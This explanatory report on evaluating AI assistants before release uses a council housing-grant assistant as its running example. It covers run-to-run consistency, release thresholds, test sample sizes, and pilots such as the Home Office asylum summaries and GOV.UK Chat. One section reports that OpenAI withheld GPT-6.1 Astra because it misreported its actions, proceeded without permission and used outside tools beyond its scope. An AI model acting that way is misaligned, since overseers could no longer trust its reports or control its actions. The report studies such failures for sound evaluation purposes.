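Studies disagree on whether an organisation would get more consistent results from a smaller, cheaper model. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways. Pinhanez and colleagues found the opposite. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of a model's ten answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were typically consistent on 50 to 80 per cent of questions at low temperatures. Three models of roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96 to 99 per cent at the lowest temperature tested.

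Both findings could be right. A larger model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly is likely to give the same short answer each time, while a customer-service task can be completed in many ways. The "small" models also differ. Those in Rabanser's study are cheaper commercial models, mostly of unpublished size, and may have far more than 8 billion parameters. The outcome consistency formula would also raise the score of a weak model that fails hard tasks every time, though the study does not show how much this contributed to the result.

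In Suzuki's test, GPT-6 Luna cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra and changed more labels when both ran through the same service (14 against 6). Claude Haiku 4.5 was also much cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, but it changed fewer labels, perhaps because it was the only model that ran at temperature 0 and without reasoning. Size and price are poor guides to whether a model's repeated runs will agree, so an organisation choosing between two models should test both on its own work.

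### Why agreement does not show correctness

Runs that all use edition 6 will probably all be wrong, but runs can also agree on a wrong answer when the documents are correct. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B answered 99 per cent of questions consistently at the lowest temperature, but its consistent answer was wrong on 29 per cent of all the questions. Singh and Vempati asked one small model 100 times for the same set of physics commands. It failed every time, so its outcome consistency was 1. The marking was somewhat harsh because it required a folder name that the prompt never mentioned, but at least 46 of the outputs also got the physics request wrong.

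Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a different type of consistency, namely whether a model agrees with its own output when later asked to judge it. For example, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then asked it to answer the new question. They tested ten models on 491 concepts. For medical concepts, they also measured how often each model repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

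Models that more often applied a concept the same way when writing and when judging also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's performance on medical exam questions. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma, because more consistent models are easier to build into an automatic process but were more prone to error in the study's data.

The evidence is only suggestive. It comes from ten models, and the link weakened substantially when the researchers left out one of their 12 tests. Within a single model, self-agreement did not predict which concepts would cause mistakes. The study also did not measure agreement between repeated runs, so it does not show that such agreement is linked to error. It is still a good reason not to treat an assistant's approval of its own answer as confirmation.

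### When disagreement should send a case to a person

Disagreement between runs is often more informative than agreement. If one run labels an application "eligible" and another labels it "not eligible", the council knows that at least one is wrong, though not which. It could run every application several times and send any with conflicting labels to a caseworker.

Repeating runs catches only some errors. If the assistant gets an application wrong in one run out of ten, two runs will disagree 18 per cent of the time, and five runs will include a disagreement 41 per cent of the time. The extra runs are usually cheap. In Suzuki's test, a call to GPT-6 Astra cost about 29 cents, so five would cost less than $1.50, compared with £8 for a human review in the earlier example.

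Pinhanez and colleagues propose a stricter rule: the model declines to answer unless at least nine of ten runs match. The table, calculated from their results, shows what would happen if an organisation sent the declined questions to a person. Figures are per hundred questions, and an answer counts as wrong if the model's most frequent choice was wrong.

| Model and temperature | Questions sent to a person | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers missed |
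|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.7 | 39 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, 1.0 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

The rule catches two-thirds of the small model's wrong answers, but people have to handle 39 of every 100 questions. It catches the smallest share of mistakes with Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent model, where it creates almost no work but misses 18 of the 19 wrong answers.

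Agreement between runs can be stronger evidence that an answer is right when the model's output is more random. In one experiment, raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the share of questions it answered consistently from 79 to 50 per cent, but increased the share of those consistent answers that were right from 73 to 86 per cent. An organisation that uses repeated runs to find doubtful cases may therefore not want the lowest temperature.

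The council should be wary of settling a disagreement by majority vote. In the housing example, the majority is wrong. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of five will be wrong 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single run. Voting helps when each run is usually right. At 90 per cent per run, the majority of five is right about 99 per cent of the time. The council can't tell from the votes alone whether each run is usually right.

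When runs disagree, the caseworker who receives the case should see both labels and the passages behind them. Seeing "not eligible, edition 6" beside "eligible, edition 7" would quickly show that the runs relied on different editions. Showing only "not eligible, 3 votes to 2" may encourage automation bias, where the caseworker accepts the system's answer without checking it.

### Identical outputs or harmless variation

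Suzuki argues that where AI assessments feed into regulated decisions, the same input and configuration should always produce identical output. This mainly helps the organisation trace the effects of changes. If the same inputs produce different outputs after it introduces new guidance or a new model, that change must be the cause, and the organisation can list the affected cases when it retests. An auditor can also regenerate an old assessment and check it against the record.

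This requires control over the software and the type of processor, which for now mostly means running downloadable models on one's own servers. Suzuki notes that medical device makers must keep technical documents for at least ten years, and a type of processor may not be available that long. These makers would therefore still need to store the outputs.

A repeatable system can still make unsound borderline decisions. The 30 labels that changed when identical prompts ran on a different processor could evidently have gone either way. A repeatable system gives the same answer every time, so the person affected never learns how close the decision was. Repeated runs would no longer reveal these cases, though Suzuki points out that an organisation could find them by deliberately varying the configuration.

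A system that gives identical outputs each time it processes the same application may still treat similar applicants differently, because no two applicants send the council exactly the same text. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions still changed how well many models performed. The council should therefore also test copies of an application in which only the name, the street or the order of the documents has changed.

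An organisation can instead decide which differences matter and ignore the rest. For the housing grant, the label, the income limit and the rule behind it would have to match in every run, while the wording of the explanation could vary. A test that required identical text would be almost useless with most current systems. In Yagubyan's experiment, the final replies matched exactly less than 5 per cent of the time, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. But someone who knows the scheme has to choose which fields must match, because some small changes of wording matter.

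Accepting variation in wording is the better choice for the council. A medical device manufacturer that already runs its own models and has to show the effect of every change has a stronger case for identical outputs.

Either organisation can reduce variation by giving the model less to do. Lee and Park did this with a prompt that made models separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before choosing. The models' answers varied less in most cases, though the researchers do not claim that the decisions were better. Singh and Vempati gave part of the work to ordinary software. On five requests, they compared models that wrote physics commands with models that only filled in named fields, which a program turned into commands. Across 42 deployments, models succeeded 21 times out of 210 when they wrote the commands and 159 times when they filled in the fields. The marking was more lenient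 for the fields, but when the researchers re-marked a subset under equal rules, that format still succeeded at least six times as often.

The council could have the assistant return only the applicant's income, address and application date. Ordinary software would then look up the limit in force, compare the figures and fill in an approved letter. Given an income of £29,200 and a date in May, the software would return "eligible" every time. The council would still have to test whether the assistant reads the same income from the payslips on repeated runs.

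## Deciding whether to release a system

Suppose the council has loaded edition 7, added the date filter and had ordinary software look up the income limit. It must now decide whether caseworkers may use the assistant on real applications. Deciding whether to put a system, or a new version of it, into real use is called the release decision. The council can release the assistant as planned, release it with limits, fix it and test it again, or reject it.

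To choose, the council runs the five checks on a large set of test applications instead of a single output. It needs a rule for turning the results into one decision, and enough test cases for the results to be reliable.

### What the developer decides and what the council decides

The council's supplier probably built the assistant on a model from another company, such as OpenAI. That company made its own release decision when it offered the model to customers. A developer can't know everything its customers will do with a model, so it looks mainly for behaviour that would be dangerous in many uses, such as the model misreporting what it has done or helping someone break into computers. The developer can't test whether the assistant finds the right edition of the council's guidance.

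The council can test how well the model reads payslips, but it has neither the staff nor the access to find out whether the model would attack another organisation's computers. It has to rely on the developer for tests of that kind, and run its own tests of everything that depends on its documents, staff and legal powers. When the developer replaces the model, the council has to decide again whether to release the system, because a model that is better overall may still be worse at reading payslips.

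### Hard limits and averages

Suppose the assistant scores 100 per cent on four checks and 80 per cent on authority to act. Its average is 96 per cent, but the council still shouldn't release it, because one payment in five goes out without a valid approval.

Some criteria therefore have to be hard limits that good results elsewhere cannot offset. These include legal requirements and limits on failures that cause serious or lasting harm. The time caseworkers save can't make up for a wrong refusal, because the refused applicant doesn't benefit from it. Averaging good and bad results is fine when the faults are small, reversible and fall on the people who also get the benefits. If the assistant's letters are a little clumsy, for example, a caseworker can spend some of the saved time tidying them.

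Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent would look good in an average. They instead treat any worsening on safety as a breach of a hard constraint. But their separate safety score is also a kind of average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in four tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a high-severity violation in one. An organisation that wants a hard limit should count the severe violations directly.

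If a system breaks a hard limit, the organisation can't release it as planned, but the system may be safe to release without the function that failed. For example, disconnecting an assistant from the payment system removes its ability to make payments, but telling it in its prompt not to make them does not. If the fault affects the system's main job but has a known cause, such as an old document in the collection, the organisation can fix it and retest. If nobody can find the cause, or the repair would cost more than the system is worth, the organisation should reject the system.

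### Setting and overriding thresholds

The head of housing should set the thresholds because they have to answer for wrong refusals. The council's lawyers should identify what the law requires. The project team can advise on what is measurable, but it shouldn't set the thresholds because it wants to see the assistant in use. A local advice charity could tell the council which mistakes hurt applicants most. Before testing starts, the council signs and dates the thresholds, the number of test cases and the method for choosing them.

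Nobody at the council can override a threshold that restates the law, but overriding one the council set itself may occasionally be right. For example, officers working by hand might wrongly refuse 3 per cent of borderline applicants, while tests suggest the assistant would wrongly refuse 1.5 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, withholding the assistant would leave more people wrongly refused than releasing it. The council could let its chief executive approve an exception in writing, with a reason and an expiry date. The project's manager should not have that power.

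### How many cases to test

A system that passes every test case may still have a failure rate above zero, because the test may have missed the cases it gets wrong. If the true failure rate is p, each case passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

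(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Even after 70 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 42 in every thousand applications, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is under 1 per cent, the council needs 299 cases without a failure.

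A rule of no failures also often rejects good systems. A system that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the rate the council allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. The council could instead test 473 cases and allow one failure. Passing that test would also show a failure rate under 1 per cent, and the same system would have a 32 per cent chance of passing. The council has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it planned 299 cases, saw one failure and then carried on to 473, it would be giving the system a second chance that the calculation doesn't allow for.

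Testing can't establish very low failure rates at a reasonable cost. Rabanser and colleagues mention an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Showing this would take about 300,000 test cases without a dangerous failure. For something that should almost never happen, such as an unauthorised payment, the council is better off having ordinary software block it.

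The formula also assumes that the test cases are representative of real applications. If 4 per cent of applicants have incomes between the old and new limits, a random sample of 299 applications will include about 12 of them. If the system makes no mistakes on those 12, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 22 per cent. The council therefore needs a separate set of 299 borderline applications if it wants to show an error rate under 1 per cent where mistakes are most likely.

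### Why repeated runs can't replace cases

The council could get 299 results much more cheaply by running one application 299 times, but it would learn only how the assistant handles that application. The original assistant would have passed such a test on an applicant with an income of £35,000.

The same problem arises when a test mixes cases and repeats. Five runs on each of 70 applications produce 350 outputs, and putting 350 into the formula gives an upper limit of 0.9 per cent. But if the assistant's mistakes depend on the circumstances of the application, the limit is still 4.2 per cent, because the test covers only 70 sets of circumstances. Near-copies also inflate the count. If a supplier makes 299 test applications by changing the names and addresses in 30 originals, the effective number of cases is closer to 30.

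Repeated runs are still useful because they measure consistency. The council can run each of its 299 applications five times and count an application as a failure if any run breaks a hard limit, which keeps the sample size at 299.

### A release table for the housing assistant

The council's release table might look like this, with invented results. Staff took 299 past applications with incomes within £2,000 of the limit, decided each one again by hand, and ran the assistant on each five times. Officers then reviewed the assistant's drafts without seeing the known answers. Staff also tried 60 times to get a payment through without a valid approval.

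| Check | Threshold | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Hard limit: every rule the assistant uses was in force on the date that matters | No failures in 299 | Pass |
| Evidence support | Hard limit: a source supports every claim that decides eligibility | No failures in 299 | Pass |
| | Average: sources support 95% of other claims | 93% | Missed: use approved wording for payment dates, the main source of errors |
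| Authority to act | Hard limit: no payment without a valid approval | 2 of 60 attempts succeeded | Fail: release only without access to payments |
| Official status | Hard limit: the letter sent is the text an officer approved, and the file contains it | No failures in 299 | Pass |
| Consistency | Average: 98% of applications get the same label in all five runs | 97% (290 of 299) | Missed: a caseworker decides any application with conflicting labels |
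| Final decision, after an officer's review | Hard limit: no wrong refusals | No failures in 299 | Pass |

The council needs the last row in addition to the five checks because an output can pass all five and still lead to a wrong decision, for example if the officer misreads it.

The council releases the assistant with limits. Both successful payment attempts used an expired authorisation, so the payment software was evidently not checking the date. The assistant can still draft assessments and letters while caseworkers make payments in the existing system. The supplier fixes the date check, and the council retests it before reconnecting the assistant.

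The head of housing can reasonably accept the missed consistency target. In the nine applications with conflicting labels, some runs gave the right answer and others returned "cannot determine". If each conflict takes a caseworker 30 minutes to resolve, conflicts add an average of 0.9 minutes per application, while the assistant saves 14 minutes in this example.

If the assistant had used an expired rule in several applications, the council would have had to fix and retest it before any release, since the fault could affect anybody. If officers had wrongly refused ten applicants and the supplier couldn't explain why, the council would have been sensible to reject the system. Even the clean result it did get is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent, which would mean up to four wrong refusals a year among 400 borderline applicants.

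### The Home Office's asylum summaries

UK Home Office staff who decide asylum claims may have to read interview transcripts of 50 pages or more. The Home Office tested a language model, the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, that summarises these transcripts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, the groups with the tool logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies they took about 49 minutes instead of 72.

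Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This was a proper way to protect the people whose claims were in the trial, but it meant that decision-makers never received the summaries specialists had identified as faulty. The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar quality, but this provides almost no evidence about whether decision-makers would notice such faults. The 23 minutes covers only the decision-makers' time, and the evaluation gives no figure for the specialists' time.

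The Home Office also acknowledged that it chose the two offices because they were available, that participants reported their own times, and that the numbers were too small to test fully for different outcomes between groups of claimants. It reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is probably six people, since only 26 answered the survey. To keep the pilot simple, the designers did not show where in the transcript each point in a summary came from. This makes it much slower to check whether the transcript supports the summary.

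The evaluation recommends fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it closely afterwards. It doesn't state an error rate that would have stopped the project, so a reader can't tell whether 9 per cent was acceptable. According to Computing, Tim Squirrell of Foxglove, a group that campaigns for fair technology in public services, wanted the rollout put on hold because nearly one summary in ten had errors. Judging the tool fairly would also require knowing how often tired officers miss things in a 50-page transcript, which the pilots didn't measure.

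In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said the tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Decision-makers must still read all the evidence, and quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Norris didn't mention specialists checking each summary. He wrote that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out", so the Home Office released the tool before it had finished planning how to monitor it.

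Much therefore depends on whether officers read the transcripts. The 23-minute saving is harmless if it comes from not having to reread a transcript they already know, but if officers are reading less of it, the main safeguard is weaker than it sounds. A related objection, from a legal opinion reported by EIN, is that the tool gives decision-makers new text instead of an index to the original. Officers can read a summary in place of the transcript, whereas an index would send them back to it. The Home Office could test whether officers read the transcripts by planting errors in the summaries of closed cases.

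### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Veja, *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and that, in some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

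A model stays within scope when it does only what the user has permitted. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a job. This improvement may be connected to the fault, because a model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

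OpenAI treated scope and honesty much like hard limits. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that gains in other areas were not enough. But these reports give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the thresholds before testing.

The company had made a different choice about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In August it could not rule out "critical" abilities in breaking into computer systems and expanded its testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then went ahead with limits. By its own account, OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first. That kind of limit probably wouldn't have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer can restrict hacking skills to a few users, but a tendency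 to misreport its work could affect anything a model does and can't be switched off separately.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also shows why a customer still has to do its own tests. OpenAI reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did, and used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool, in a simulation. That is a very large test by the council's standards, but it covers OpenAI's own programming work, and adding more programming tasks would not make it representative of housing applications.

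### US rules for high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set testing duties for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that AI used in this way to decide access to public housing is high-impact, so a federal version of the council's assistant would probably qualify.

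Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the supplier won't give access to the model or its data, the agency must test in some other way, such as sending requests and examining the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official who has received those comments signs to accept the risk. The agency must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements.

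The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. Agencies must stop using a system if they can't properly reduce its risks, but they decide what counts as proper. An official could therefore accept a system that gets one case in ten wrong if the required paperwork is complete.

Its rules on exceptions are more precise. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make the decision personally, give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver each year. These rules are valuable because they make exceptions visible, but they have a weakness, since the officer who grants the waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

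Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or returned them to development. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed no completed independent review. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The rule took some systems out of use, but a completed entry doesn't show how good the testing was. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that government auditors also found in March that OMB's guidance was unclear on how to evaluate and audit systems that handle sensitive information.

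Agencies can also avoid the duties by concluding that a use is not high-impact. On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on which uses count as high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that an AI summary of a job application generally isn't high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying documents, but it is if the official just approves the output.

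This follows the memorandum's wording, but it is circular. The agency's duty to test the system depends on whether the official's review is independent, and testing is the best way to find that out. An agency should want evidence about its own staff, like that from the food-stamp trial, before deciding that the testing duties don't apply.

### Testing under real conditions

People often object that release tests differ from real use, in which applicants send blurred photographs, officers get tired, and rules change. The Home Office's specialists may not be there to remove bad summaries.

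Releasing the assistant in stages partly solves the problem. The council could begin with shadow running, in which caseworkers decide every application as before while the assistant processes the same applications in the background. This tests the assistant on real blurred photographs without affecting any applicant, but it duplicates some work and can't show how officers react to the assistant's answers. The council could then let one team use the assistant on real cases, with a second officer checking every refusal.

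A staged release can still harm the people in its first stage, so it needs its own hard limits. M-25-21 is fairly loose here. It exempts pilots from the minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still follow the requirements where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The exemption could cover many systems. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 federal uses of AI, most of them in pilots or not yet deployed. Giving each pilot a fixed end date would keep it from becoming a permanent way to avoid the tests.

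### Keeping the test honest

A team under pressure to release can pass a test without improving the system, most simply by retesting until it passes. A system that fails 4.2 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of getting through a 70-case test without a failure. If the team tests the unchanged system on five fresh sets of 70 cases, the chance of at least one such pass rises to 23 per cent. The release document should therefore list every attempt, including the failed ones.

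Retesting on the same cases is also a problem, because the supplier may have adjusted the system until it got those cases right. Vought encourages agencies to check that suppliers aren't training their systems on the test data. The council can go further by keeping the test applications secret and using new ones after each repair.

Independent testing makes both tricks harder, but some testers are more independent than others. The reviewer under M-25-21 works for the agency that wants the system. A written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page shows that the Home Office agreed its evaluation methods with the Cabinet Office, which is some protection against a badly designed study. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the chief inspector of borders and immigration to investigate the tools independently. The inspector would be better placed to publish an unwelcome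 result. For the council, a neighbouring council could choose the test cases and hold the answers, and the council could later do the same for its neighbour. The neighbour's officers would know how housing grants work and would have no stake in the project.

### What delay costs

Careful testing takes time, and people may be worse off while they wait. If an officer needs half an hour to decide each of the 299 test applications by hand, this step alone takes about 150 hours, or four weeks for one person. With 500 applications a month and 14 minutes saved on each, the council loses nearly 120 hours of staff time for every month of delay, and applicants wait longer for their grants.

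The council has to compare this with the harm from releasing too early. If 4 per cent of applicants fall between the two income limits, the original assistant would have produced about 20 wrong refusals a month, and officers might not have caught many of them. Four weeks of testing is easy to justify on those figures, but would be harder to justify for a tool that only corrects spelling.

Delays can also be shorter than they first appear. According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was seven weeks after the company confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Reusing earlier work can save time too. M-25-21 tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks. If the council later wanted the assistant to handle a second grant with the same income test, it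 could reuse the payment and record-keeping results, but it would need new cases for any rule that differed.

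## Moving from a pilot to wide use

Suppose the council's first team uses the assistant to assess 400 applications a month, the assistant gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and an officer spends six minutes reviewing each assessment. That makes eight errors and 40 hours of review a month. If a hundred councils of the same size then adopt the assistant, it will assess 40,000 applications a month. At the same rates, it will make 800 errors and need 4,000 hours of review, which is full-time work for about 27 people.

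The error rate hasn't changed, so a manager who looks only at percentages won't notice a difference. But if the councils don't hire more reviewers, the original 40 hours of review time allow only 3.6 seconds per application. Officers who catch 70 per cent of errors when they have six minutes per application would leave 240 of the 800 errors uncorrected at that pace, but nearly all of them if they had only 3.6 seconds.

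### The same mistake many times

Officers working by hand also make mistakes, but the mistakes vary from one officer to another. One misreads a payslip, and another forgets the exemption for disabled applicants. If each of 40,000 monthly decisions had an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the number of errors would be between about 745 and 855 in 19 months out of 20.

The assistant's errors can all have one cause. If the income limit rises again and the shared collection still holds the old figure, the assistant may refuse everyone whose income falls between the two limits. If they make up 4 per cent of applicants, that would be 16 wrong refusals a month in the pilot and 1,600 across the hundred councils. Applying again wouldn't help them, whereas someone refused because an officer misread the rule might reapply and get a second officer who reads it correctly.

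GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for official guidance, shows how wide use could spread an error. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes questions that tax expert Dan Neidle put to it after its launch in May 2026. He asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot answered that the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", leaving out the £100,000 threshold. A phone adviser might make the same mistake, but the chatbot could repeat it to many parents.

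When an AI system repeats a mistake, a single correction can stop it everywhere, whereas correcting scattered human errors means retraining hundreds of people. The harm a repeated mistake does therefore depends largely on how soon somebody notices it.

### When output outgrows review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured as the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

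Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI accounted for only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46.

Review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

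These percentages understate the change. If the share with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total volume tripled, the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

Developers at the company reversed no larger a share of accepted changes than before, and fixes soon after a change didn't become more common. This is fair evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and some of the lost review may have been of little use. But He and colleagues point out that these measures don't cover defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. A council has even less reason to be reassured, because it can't undo a wrong refusal as easily as a programmer can undo a change.

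The study covers one enthusiastic company with no limit on AI spending, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Evidence from public software projects on whether AI-assisted code gets less review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, though somebody may have looked at them without leaving a comment.

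He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For the housing assistant, the councils might check only a sample of clear awards and keep full review for refusals. If 15 per cent of 40,000 applications end in refusal, full review would take 600 hours a month instead of 4,000.

### Whether wider use pays

More AI output doesn't necessarily mean more profit. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion said their firm was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller firms the share stayed at 22 per cent. Across all respondents, 37 per cent credited AI with some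 effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

This doesn't show that scaling brings no profit. The 37 per cent figure includes small firms, where scaling of agents hadn't increased. It also counts firms with any effect at all, so it wouldn't rise if firms that already benefited began to benefit more. And profits may take longer than a year to appear.

Still, costs could offset some of the gain. A fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while output per developer rose about 1.7 times.

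All the McKinsey figures are self-reported, and respondents may not know how much of their firm's profit came from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if executives believe they are falling behind or need help to profit from AI. The flat profit figure is perhaps the more believable of the two results because it is less favourable to AI, but it could also help McKinsey sell consultancy.

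### Widening in stages

An organisation can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by increasing use in steps. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds GOV.UK Chat, expanded the system's use this way over more than two years. It began with internal tests in which colleagues from across government tried to break the system, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024).

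| Stage | Who used it | What GDS found |
|---|---|---|
| Early trial | A dozen people | Positive results |
| Private pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited, of whom hundreds took part | Nearly 70% found it useful, but accuracy fell short |
| Web pilot | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | Some people got no answer because of how they phrased the question |
| App pilot | 641 people, 2,670 questions in four weeks | GDS could test its changes since the web pilot |
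| Unpublicised release, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 people, more than 15,000 questions | The same level of performance as in the app pilot |
| Official launch, 14 May 2026 | Open to all users of the app | |

Most users in the 2023 pilot of GOV.UK Chat were satisfied with its answers, but GDS considered the answers too inaccurate for a government website (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). User satisfaction alone would therefore have been a poor reason to widen access.

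*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) sets out the six criteria GDS used to judge its chatbot's answers. Answers had to follow the official pages the system retrieved, be relevant, factually accurate, complete and reliable, and avoid embarrassing the government. Relevance included how many questions the chatbot answered. Each change was meant to improve at least one criterion without making another worse, a rule that prevents trade-offs an average score would hide.

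The decision to open access followed in March 2026. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76 to 90 per cent and that the chatbot answered 88 per cent of questions within its scope. All 508 attempts to trick it into inappropriate answers had failed. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), GDS then released the chatbot without publicity and compared its performance with the pilot's. This was a sensible way to see real use before a publicity campaign brought in many more users.

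The announcements don't give a minimum score for any of the six criteria, so readers can't tell whether 90 per cent was the target or the best result available. If that rate held during the unpublicised release, up to 1,500 of the 15,000 answers fell short of GDS's standard. GDS says such answers are often incomplete, and the childcare answer shows how much harm an omission can do.

The housing assistant could go from 400 applications a month to 4,000 and then to 40,000. A fault that affects one application in 2,000 probably won't appear among the first 400, but is likely to appear among 4,000. Each stage should also include the conditions expected in the next. If the income limit changes in April, a stage that ends in March can't show how the assistant handles the change. If specialists check every output during the pilot, as in the Home Office's trial of asylum summaries, one stage has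 to run without their checks before wide release.

### Sampling after release

When officers can't review everything, they can check a random sample. If a share p of outputs is wrong and officers check n of them, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one error. About one such sample in eight will therefore contain none. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, which automation bias makes unlikely.

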